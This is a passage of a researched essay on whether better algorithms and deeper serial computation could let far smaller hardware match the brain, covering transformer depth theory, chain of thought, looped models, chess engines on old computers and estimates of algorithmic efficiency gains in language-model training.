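For the kinds of artificial neural networks used in practice, researchers have proved that limiting the number of layers can greatly increase the number of units needed to compute some functions. In 2016 Matus Telgarsky built an example from a function that folds a line segment in half. One layer of two simple units can make a fold, and each further layer folds the result again. After 20 layers, 40 units have produced a zigzag with about a million straight pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend, so the same zigzag takes about a million units. Telgarsky also proved more generally that for any k, there is a network with roughly k³ layers of fixed width that no k-layer network can even approximate unless it has more than 2ᵏ units.

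In the same year, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a function that a modest network with two hidden layers can approximate well. With only one hidden layer, the number of units needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The function depends only on a point's distance from the centre, so it is less contrived than a million-piece zigzag.

Both results are far from anything a brain does. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, point out that the known examples either compare networks of only two or three layers or use wildly oscillating functions. Proving such a gap for better-behaved functions and deeper networks faces the same obstacles as proving one for threshold circuits.

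Anything people can do in a second has a solution that is about a hundred steps deep and no larger than a brain. Nobody knows whether it also has a much smaller solution that is, say, a million steps deep. In a discussion with Cannell, Byrnes imagined a method for processing images that takes 1,000 sequential steps and far fewer operations than the brain's. Evolution couldn't have found it, because neurons are too slow to run it. AI researchers, who borrowed from the brain, might have missed it too. Byrnes found it fairly plausible that long chains of steps aren't much use for images, but he wasn't confident of this, and was even less confident about reasoning and planning.

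His example of the trade-off was the sine function. A program that has to calculate a sine in two clock ticks must look it up in a giant table of stored answers. With ten ticks, the program can first reduce the angle to a standard range and use a smaller table. With 200 ticks, it can use a formula and no table at all. If the brain is full of such giant tables, a faster machine could do without most of them.

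Cannell replied that parallel methods usually take only slightly more operations than serial ones. He added that serial speed is hard to increase, since a conventional processor with tens of billions of transistors has at most a few dozen cores, which run at clock speeds not much higher than a graphics card's. He is right about the hardware, but the table above shows that parallel methods take slightly more operations for some tasks and far more for others. Neither man could say which kind of task thinking is.

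### The price of going serial on a desktop

A desktop computer gets nearly all of its operations from parallel hardware. A program that runs as a single chain of steps leaves that hardware idle, so it must use far fewer operations than a wasteful parallel program on the graphics card to run faster. How many fewer depends on how strictly serial the program is. The figures below compare a processor core running at five billion cycles a second with the RTX 4090's peak of 83 trillion FLOP/s.

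| What the core does | Operations per second | How many times more the card does |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of floating-point operations, each taking about four ticks | 1.25 billion | 66,000 |
| One operation per tick | 5 billion | 17,000 |
| 32 operations per tick, using the core's own parallel arithmetic units | 160 billion | 520 |

A purely serial method therefore has to reduce the work by a factor of about 17,000 to break even. The last row isn't really serial, but many programs could use some of its parallelism.

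The card rarely reaches its peak speed, which helps the serial method. If a program needs one byte from memory for every operation, as Cannell expects of a single mind, the card's bandwidth limits the program to about a trillion operations per second. The break-even saving then falls to about 200. But memory can slow the core even more. Fetching an item from main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, so a program that did this at every step would manage only ten million steps per second. To run fast, a serial program has to keep its working data in the few tens of megabytes of fast memory inside the processor.

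With the table of links, the core can finish before the card even though the operation count narrowly favors the card. The serial method takes 10,000 times fewer lookups, and by operation count it would need 17,000 times fewer to match the card. But each of the card's ten million lookups moves at least about twelve bytes, so the job takes about 120 microseconds if that data has to come from the card's main memory. The core can hold the whole table in its fast memory and wait perhaps ten nanoseconds for each lookup, so it finishes in about ten microseconds.

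A home computer from 1995 or a 286 doesn't face this choice, because it has no parallel hardware to leave idle. Any saving from a deeper method is pure gain. But to do work that takes the brain 10¹⁴ operations per second, the 1995 computer would need to cut the number of operations by a factor of 460,000, and the 286 by a factor of 28 million. If all of human thought were as wasteful as pointer doubling on a million-entry table, a serial method would still leave the 1995 computer short by a factor of 46, and the 286 by a factor of 2,800. A larger table would give a larger saving, so this doesn't rule either machine out, but the waste would have to be huge and present in nearly all of human thought.

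Byrnes suggested a less extreme design, with a big parallel processor for most of the work and a small, fast serial one beside it. Perhaps only a few parts of the brain's algorithm would benefit greatly from long chains of steps, and the brain uses a lot of tissue to make up for not being able to run them. An ordinary gaming PC already has both kinds of processor. In the 0.3 seconds Byrnes allows for a thought, one core of the serial processor could take 1.5 billion steps in sequence, while the brain has time for about thirty.

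The serial part would have to be small, because the core does one operation for every 17,000 the card can do. If more than about 0.006% of the operations have to run in a single chain, the card is idle most of the time. That limit still allows many more sequential steps than the thirty the process has now. How much work the design would save depends on what share of the brain is devoted to workarounds. If half of it is, removing all of them at most halves the work, however efficient the serial replacement is.

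### Language models and the depth of a pass

Researchers can test these ideas on language models, which can do intellectual work. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that breaks text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time and can combine each token with information from the tokens before it. A single pass therefore has the same number of layers however long or hard the problem is.

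A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what shallow threshold circuits of moderate size can compute. If the usual conjectures are true, it can't track which of five cups hides a ball after an arbitrarily long series of swaps, or always tell whether a path connects two points in an arbitrarily large network.

A fixed number of layers can still handle inputs up to a certain length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, because the layers can use doubling tricks much like the one for links. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough to follow a series of up to 107 swaps, or to find paths among 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 swaps and 2.1 billion points. Widening the layers instead is impractical, because the width would have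 to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

These figures mean that suitable settings of the network exist, though training might not find them. But when Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on hard tasks like the cup-and-ball one, the networks needed about as much depth as the theory predicted.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that a transformer can use the doubling trick to follow k links through a text with about log₂ k + 2 layers, which is eleven layers for 1,000 links. The network doesn't need to be wide. A transformer already processes every token, whether or not the chain passes through it, so the wasted lookups are part of the computation in any normal pass.

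If eighty layers can follow hundreds of thousands of swaps, a hundred neural steps can replace a very long sequence of steps on any task that doubling can shorten. Having only a hundred steps is a serious limit only for tasks that can't be shortened, or whose shortcut takes too many operations.

Most of these limits rest on unproved conjectures, but Chen and his colleagues proved one without any. Their task is to apply a series of functions, each of which needs the result of the one before. A transformer with L + 1 layers can apply L functions with very few parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), while one with L layers needs vastly more as the text gets longer. Their proof avoids the usual obstacles because this kind of transformer processes each token without using later ones.

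The theorem describes what happens as texts grow without limit, and it doesn't rule out any models at realistic sizes. It rules out an L-layer model only if the number of attention heads, multiplied by the size of each head and the number of bits in each number, is less than n raised to the power 1/2⁴ᴸ, where n is the length of the text in tokens. For a two-layer model and a text of a million tokens, that limit is 1.06, which any real model exceeds.

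### Adding steps by writing them down

A transformer can get around the limit on its depth by writing out the intermediate steps of a solution, which researchers call a chain of thought. It produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later passes can build on earlier results. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a solution of 1,000 tokens can involve 96,000 layers in sequence. Chen and his colleagues proved that even a one-layer transformer can apply their series of functions with few parameters if it writes down each result.

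Liu and his colleagues collect evidence that these extra steps help more than the same amount of computation done in parallel. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck tested models on four sets of mathematics questions of varying difficulty, using either one long chain of reasoning or a majority vote over several shorter attempts. With the same total number of tokens, the longer chains consistently did better. In a similar comparison on PhD-level science questions, adding more votes eventually stopped helping, while longer chains kept improving the score until they filled the model's context window.

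Robot control is an even clearer case of depth reducing the total work. In a simulated humanoid, control networks with eight layers of 256 units did better than networks with four layers of 4,096 units. The number of connections between two layers is the product of their widths, so the deeper network had roughly a hundredth as many connections. A faster machine would need this kind of saving, but the extra depth was only four layers, which a brain could also manage.

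Liu and his colleagues conclude from such results that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation. They argue that reasoning in mathematics, predicting the motion of many colliding bodies and making long series of decisions are all "inherently serial". They caution that their arguments are about the worst cases of each problem, and that a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up or give an approximate answer that is good enough. These caveats matter for minds because a human-level mind only has to do as well as people do, and people can predict where a thrown ball will land without simulating every molecule of air.

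Writing also uses a great deal of computation per step. GPT-3 performs hundreds of billions of operations for every token, even when the step is only carrying a 1, which a processor core can do in a single operation. A language model that writes and runs a short program instead of doing long arithmetic in words is using the mixed design that Byrnes described.

A model can also learn to take several steps within one pass, but training it to do so takes more examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers on facts about 500 invented people, such as who each one's teacher was. The models then had to answer questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing out any intermediate steps. For questions that combined two facts, 20,000 training questions were enough. Questions that combined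 three facts needed ten times as many, and those that combined four needed a hundred times as many.

The researchers examined a trained model and found that it looked up the people in the chain one after another, in successive layers, so the number of layers it needed grew in proportion to the number of facts. It didn't use the doubling trick, perhaps because the facts were in the network's own parameters instead of in the text. Longer chains required more training data mainly because they allowed more combinations of relationships. When the researchers allowed only one relationship in each of the first two positions, four-fact questions needed no more training data than two-fact ones. Training on easier questions before harder ones also greatly reduced the extra data needed, but didn't eliminate it. A limit on sequential steps can therefore increase the amount of training data needed even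 when the finished network is no larger.

### Running the same layers again

Looped models add depth without writing out intermediate text, by passing their input through the same block of layers several times. They can therefore take more steps with the same number of parameters. That would suit a desktop computer, which is often limited by memory more than by processing speed. *Ouro*, a family of looped language models from 2025, needs a third to a half as many parameters as ordinary models of similar ability, according to *Looped World Models* (2026).

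The saving in parameters isn't a saving in work. Running one block four times takes as many operations as running four different blocks once. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what the repetition achieves by training 116 small models, some of which ran their middle layers two, four or eight times. All of them were equally deep. The results fit a simple formula:

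effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop

where r is the number of times the model goes round the loop. If the exponent were 1, running a block again would be as good as adding a new one. If it were 0, running it again would be useless. At 0.46, four passes make the looped part worth about 1.9 times its actual size. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but it costs as much to train as an ordinary model with a billion. In other words, it saves about 30% of the memory and takes about 70% more computation.

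The exponent depends on how the model is designed and trained. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and his colleagues gave the model several parallel channels for carrying information from one loop to the next, and fell to 0.38 when they used a common training shortcut that adjusts the network based on only the last few loops. Their models were tiny by current standards, although one test with about twenty times as much computation gave a similar gap between looped and ordinary models.

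Looping helps with some abilities more than others. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites an experiment in which looped models did about as well on reasoning as ordinary models of the same depth, but much worse on tasks that required memorised facts. This makes sense because looping gives a model more steps but no more room to store knowledge. It also weakens the case that fast serial hardware can make up for a small memory. Even with reasoning, more loops don't always help. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes how looped models scale unreliably when they run for more loops.

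Depth has produced striking results in very small networks that only solve puzzles. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters, about a 25,000th as many as GPT-3. It starts with a guess at the answer and improves it by passing it through the same two layers hundreds of times. She reported that it solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which test the ability to work out a rule for changing coloured grids from a few examples, and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Both scores were comparable to those of leading language models at the time, which had thousands of times as many parameters.

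A network of that size would fit in a 1995 home computer with room for 32 MB of memory, although it would run very slowly. But each copy can solve only the one kind of puzzle it was trained on, and it can't read or hold a conversation. Its training also included the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. Its results are good evidence that many passes through a small network can replace a large one when a task needs a lot of reasoning and hardly any knowledge, but most intellectual work needs both.

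## How far better algorithms have cut hardware needs in well-defined tasks

Gains in algorithmic efficiency can be measured for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating a particular chess player or sorting a list. You run an old program and a new one until both reach the target. The gain is the ratio of the computation the old program needed to the computation the new one needed. Nobody can measure how much hardware a better-designed mind would save, because nobody has built one.

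### Chess on old computers

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The machine had 30 ordinary 120 MHz processors and 480 chips designed only for chess, and it could examine about 200 million positions per second. A common home computer of the time had a single 300 MHz processor.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post by hippke on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, would match Kasparov on a 100 MHz 486. The 486 is a home computer processor from 1994 that does about 70 million instructions per second. To make the estimate, hippke slowed Stockfish down by limiting how many positions it could examine, and simulated 10,000 games against slower copies of the program and against older programs.

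He repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using benchmarks of Stockfish itself on old processors, and revised the date to 1997. The PC programs of their day reached that level only around 2006, so better software could have replaced about ten years of hardware progress.

Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating. A player rated 400 above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in games between them. Kasparov's rating was about 2860. The first two columns below come from hippke's 2021 results. The third is the number of positions divided by the 6,200 per second that he lists for a 75 MHz Pentium.

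| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating | Time per move on a 1995 Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 47 minutes |
| 1.09 million | 3205 | 3 minutes |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 11 seconds |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 0.7 seconds |

In the 1997 match, each player had two hours for the first forty moves, an average of three minutes per move. At that pace, the 1995 Pentium would be rated more than 300 points above Kasparov, so hippke's date of 1997 looks cautious. By the same calculation, a 386 from 1989, which examined about 1,000 positions per second, would be rated near 3000.

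These figures may overstate how well the old machines could play. In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke said that his test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. (He later reported that the amount of memory changes its rating by only a few points.) The ratings also come from games between programs, so they may not predict results against people exactly. And hippke warns that the speeds he matched to each year could be off by a factor of a few. But even at a sixteenth of its speed, the 1995 Pentium would still play close to Kasparov's level. So with the right program, a home computer from 1995 could probably have played chess as well as the world champion.

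It is less clear whether anyone could have written that program in 1995. Paul Christiano raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Some of the knowledge in modern chess programs came from playing or analysing enormous numbers of games on large computers. The tests left out libraries of opening moves and tables of solved endgames, but Stockfish's rules for judging a position still benefited from years of testing on fast machines. The ten-year gap therefore overstates what cleverer programmers could have achieved with the hardware of the time, although this earlier work doesn't affect how much compute the finished program needs to run.

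Christiano also wanted to separate software that is better on any machine from software that only makes better use of a powerful one, so he proposed running new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke tried the latter. He started with Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 of its games against a current Stockfish, so he could not measure the gap. He then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, while good home processors had become only eight times faster. He attributed 50% to 70% of the improvement over those eight years to software, though he tested only very fast games.

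Other researchers give hardware more of the credit. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of the progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. In chess and Go, the share depends on the standard of play you choose. A 1990s program may need an enormous amount of computation to match a 2021 one, so software seems to account for nearly all the progress. If the standard is 1990s play, faster hardware can easily reach it, and software seems to matter less.

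Software also makes up for less when the machine is very slow. Each row of the table has a sixteenth as many positions as the one above. The first cut lowers Stockfish's rating by about 100 points, the second by about 400 and the third by about 900. In his first post, hippke guessed that better chess software would never make up for more than about a thousandfold difference in hardware. He also found that Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, did worse on slow machines than Stockfish. It needed about twice as much computation to reach a rating of 3000, and some networks wouldn't fit on old machines. These results are a bad sign for running a mind on a 286, especially if the mind is a neural network.

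### Smaller than an insect's brain

Christiano said in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes quotes him in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and checks the claim against AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks a network of that type can play superhuman chess with fewer than 50 million parameters. A honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses, so the network would have less than a twentieth as many parameters as the bee has synapses.

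The comparison is less favorable if you count operations. AlphaZero's type of network applies most of its parameters separately to each of the board's 64 squares, so a network with 50 million parameters does about 3 billion multiplications for every position. If a bee's synapses receive spikes at the same rate as a human's, between 0.1 and 1 per second, its brain handles 100 million to a billion synaptic events per second. Evaluating one position would then take at least as many operations as a bee's brain performs in three seconds, and the network evaluates many positions before each move.

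Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, supports Christiano better. By hippke's first estimate, it needs about 70 million instructions per second to match Kasparov, slightly less than the low figure for the bee. The human brain handles up to 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, about 1.4 million times as many. To run a human-level mind, a 1995 home computer would have to use about 460,000 times fewer operations than the brain, so a saving that large is possible at least for chess.

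But chess, like mental arithmetic, probably makes unusually poor use of a brain. Christiano thought that science makes better use of one, though nobody knows how much better. He also found it conceivable that a mind as smart as a crow but designed for science could do science much better than people.

### Records from other tasks

Chess could be a lucky case, so researchers have looked for similar gains elsewhere. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compiled records for MIRI from game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (the mathematics of planning), machine learning and Boolean satisfiability. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

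| Task | Rate of improvement | Contribution of software |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 50 Elo points a year for four decades | about half |
| Go | about one handicap stone a year for three decades | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | records grew by 5.5 digits a year | unclear, as computing power grew 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | varied | about half |
| Boolean satisfiability | 5% to 15% a year in competitions | all of it, as the hardware was fixed |
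| Mixed integer programming | speed roughly doubled every year | all of it, as the hardware was fixed |
| Machine learning | accuracy rose more and more slowly | not separated |

Grace found that software had contributed between half as much as hardware and about as much. Progress was usually gradual. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* likewise finds no jump equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018. Improvements came from many small advances, which gives little support to the idea that one insight will suddenly make a task need thousands of times less computation.

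The most impressive gains are in linear programming, which finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, when all the costs and limits are simple sums. Robert Bixby, the head of a company that sells linear programming software, reported that by 2004 better algorithms had made these programs 3,300 times faster, and better hardware had made them a further 1,600 times faster. The algorithms improved little between 2004 and 2011.

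Bixby also tested programs for a harder version of the problem, mixed integer programming, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. He ran successive versions of the programs on the same hardware and the same collection of nearly 1,900 real problems. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculate from his results that the programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That compounds to a factor of nearly 700,000, compared with about 1,500 from hardware. Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby had a commercial reason to show large gains, and that they knew of no related field with faster progress. Thorsten Koch and colleagues later compared old and new programs on old and new computers and found much smaller gains. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer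 vision*, summarise those gains as a factor of 20 from hardware, 9 from software for linear programming and about 50 from software for mixed integer programming.

In an even more striking and often quoted case, Martin Grötschel, an expert on optimisation, described a production plan that would have taken 82 years to compute in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. A report to the US president, quoted in brianpeiris's *Algorithms Rule Performance* (2016), attributes a factor of 43,000 in the speedup to better algorithms and 1,000 to faster processors. Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose the example because the speedup was so large.

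### A hundred families of algorithms

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid hand-picked examples by reviewing 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each solving one kind of problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size than that of earlier algorithms in its family.

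Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% per year on average, usually because someone had replaced a method whose steps grew exponentially with one whose steps grew far more slowly. Large problems benefited most:

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
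| 1,000 items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

The best algorithm for finding a point's nearest neighbour is 15 times faster than the first algorithm with 100 points, and about 4 million times faster with 100 million points. It is unclear which problem size best represents thinking, because a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses but a person rarely considers more than a few things at once.

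Some families have stopped improving because they are already close to the best possible. One example is sorting a list by comparing its items two at a time. A million items have so many possible orders that any method of this kind needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Bubble sort, a simple method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, can need 500 billion. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than about 19 million. Replacing bubble sort with merge sort therefore cuts the worst case by a factor of about 26,000, and no other comparison method could cut it by more than another 3%.

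Nobody has proved a similar limit for human-level thinking. If one exists, nobody knows whether the brain is far from it, like bubble sort, or close to it, like merge sort. The survey doesn't show this, because it compares programs only with earlier programs. It also covers only algorithms that guarantee exact answers, while most human thinking produces approximate ones. Sherry and Thompson note that approximate methods may have drawn researchers away from exact ones, so their survey could miss some of the progress most relevant to a mind.

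### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

When Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much improvement people could get from existing hardware, he cited a result by Hernandez and Brown. They had measured the fall in the computation needed to train a network to the standard of AlexNet, which set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012 because it was unusually good at labelling photographs. The target was to include the right label among five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in a standard test. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could reach it with 44 times less training compute, using 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as much computation for each pass. Chips improving at their traditional rate would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

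Some of the 44-fold gain comes from AlexNet's faults. AlexNet reached almost its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. They also gave every network except AlexNet a smoother schedule for reducing the size of its training adjustments, which often improved the newer networks' measured efficiency two- to fourfold. If it had helped AlexNet as much, the gain would have been between 11- and 22-fold. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes another source of waste, two oversized layers that together take up 164 MB.

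Hernandez and Brown think their figure is more likely to be too low than too high. They did little to tune the newer networks to reach AlexNet's modest accuracy, and they used an improved version of AlexNet as the starting point for comparison. They also had no way to measure how much AlexNet had improved on everything before it.

Erdil and Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred image-recognition networks. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, compared with every 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's earlier study. At that faster rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 650 over seven years. But their range for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, so the seven-year gain could be anywhere from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2 million. They also show that Hernandez and Brown's rate can change about tenfold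 depending on whether the target is easy or hard.

A desktop machine would benefit more directly from savings in the compute needed to run a model. Hernandez and Brown found an 18-fold reduction over five years for networks that matched AlexNet, though they had fewer examples of this kind of saving. Newer designs don't always help small machines. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who updated a 1989 network for recognising handwritten digits. Modern training techniques more than halved its errors without extra computation or data, but a tiny transformer using the same amount of computation performed poorly.

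### Why the gains may not carry over

Researchers study tasks they can measure, and Grace warns that such tasks probably improve faster than the things people care about. A chess programmer can play thousands of games overnight and keep whatever change wins more of them. Nobody has such a test for being a good scientist, which makes it harder to find a more efficient design for a mind but doesn't show that none exists.

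Hernandez and Brown argue that the records leave out the largest gains, because measurement can begin only once a program has done the task. They suggest that enlarging an earlier game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo, which beat leading Go professionals in 2016 and 2017, might have taken at least a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo did. If this holds for general intelligence, the first human-level AI will already need far less computation than cruder designs would, but it could still need far more hardware than a desktop has.

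A gain may also depend on features of a particular task. Stockfish works out which lines of play it can safely ignore and judges positions by rules about pieces and squares, which are useless for writing a contract. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain in image recognition to more general methods, such as leaving out unneeded connections and letting information skip past layers, which can be used in networks for many tasks. They think these methods might still bring only small savings on some kinds of reasoning. Some gains are also much larger on large machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the gain it can account for in language models' training efficiency to the switch to transformers, whose advantage over an older type of network grows with the amount of computation.

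## How much more efficient the training of language models has become

AlexNet's accuracy was for years a useful fixed target for measuring efficiency in image recognition, but most tests of language models soon become too easy to serve that purpose. Researchers instead estimate training efficiency statistically. They collect the scores, training compute and release dates of many models, then fit a formula that separates the effect of more computation from the effect of better software, which includes both algorithms and training data.

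Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use one of the simplest formulas:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k is how much a model gains from extra computation, and b is the quality of its software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

yearly efficiency gain = e^(Δb/k)

Few models have taken all the same tests, so the researchers combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They used these results to estimate both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 (2023) scores 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 2.65.

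The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family differ in size but share the same data and methods. On average, k was 0.168, so ten times as much computation raises a model's score by about 0.39. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same score.

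The result depends heavily on k. The yearly gain is a factor of 4 with the k from LLaMA 2 alone, and about 20 with the k from LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error included, it ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50.

An earlier study, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. It starts from this formula:

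loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and the other letters are constants. The researchers treated better software as if it made N and D grow each year, and fitted the formula to about 230 models. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

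Over nine years, that rate compounds to a factor of about 22,000. But the researchers found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, and they warned against relying on the extrapolation.

### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates are higher. In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving by about a factor of 4 per year. The same year, Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team got a median of 16 and settled on a guess of 20. Anson Ho, first author on both studies above, reviewed the evidence in *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. His best guess was 10, though he said it could easily change.

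| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times, using later data |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4 times | none given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Ho, for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |

Estimates disagree partly because studies measure performance differently. The 2024 study used loss on a few old collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia. Better training data improves a model's answers to exam questions much more than its predictions of those texts, so studies that use benchmarks tend to find faster progress. Developers can also train models specifically for the benchmarks, which raises scores more than it raises real ability.

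Scher's figure is higher mainly because it measures catch-up progress, which is how much less compute later developers need to match a performance level that others have already reached. He picked a score, found the models that had reached it, and measured how quickly their training compute fell. Later developers can copy published methods and train on the first model's answers. When a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, the usual count of its training compute leaves out whatever its developers used on the larger model.

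This method can also give very inaccurate estimates when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone would give a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or a factor of about 244 million per year.

The 2024 statistical study assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Amodei's guess is broader because he included ways of running a model more efficiently on the chips.

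The most reasonable reading is still that training becomes several times more efficient each year, because methods with different faults give similar estimates. But at Ho's rate of ten times a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released almost six years later. Ho himself finds this hard to believe, because the two designs are not very different.

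### Looking for the inventions

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the specific inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They began with ablation experiments, which remove one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer and swapped in older versions of its parts, such as the way it represents word order, the way it keeps signals within a normal range, and the method that adjusts its parameters during training. Then they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

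Most of the newer parts saved less than a factor of two each, and their savings overlapped. The individual gains, including the transformer's, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. Adding generous estimates from other papers for changes the experiments didn't cover still left the total under 100 for small models.

They then checked whether the gains grow with scale. For this they compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. They trained both kinds at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and found that loss falls as a power of training compute, C:

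LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

The small difference between the exponents compounds, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, it needed about 77 times less at the scale of typical models in 2017. A transformer with four of its newer parts removed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those parts save about the same proportion of computation at any scale.

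The second gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided computation between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with more computation to use most of it for a larger model and relatively little for more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues treat a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as typical of notable models in 2023. By their formulas, the older advice would use that computation to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens, while the newer advice would train one with about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens. A developer who follows the newer advice can match the larger model's loss with 3.7 times less computation.

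| Change | Saving in training compute at the 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times |
| Balancing text with model size | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts as twice a tenfold one. The 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain is 6.5 times as large as this total. They suggest that better data, errors in their exponents or many small inventions could account for the rest.

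These numbers are extrapolated from experiments that took three days on eight graphics cards and stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the 2023 scale. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anything from 485 to 35,860. The comparison may also understate the LSTM's efficiency, because nobody has spent as much effort on tuning large LSTMs as on tuning large transformers. The gain from balancing assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice until 2022, which often isn't known.

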